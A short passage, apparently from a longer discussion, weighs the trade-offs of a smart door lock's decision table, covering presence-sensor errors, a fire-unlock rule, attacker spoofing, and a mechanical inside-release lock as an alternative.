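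The presence sensor can also be wrong. If it misses a sleeping child, the table treats the house as empty and keeps the door locked. It would be safer to apply the fire rule unless there is strong evidence that nobody is inside, but an attacker would then no longer need to fake anyone's presence.

A lock that always opens from the inside without a key would avoid most of these difficulties, because people could escape while the door stayed locked to outsiders. The fire rule would then not have to require "unlock" in any state, though firefighters might have to break the door down.
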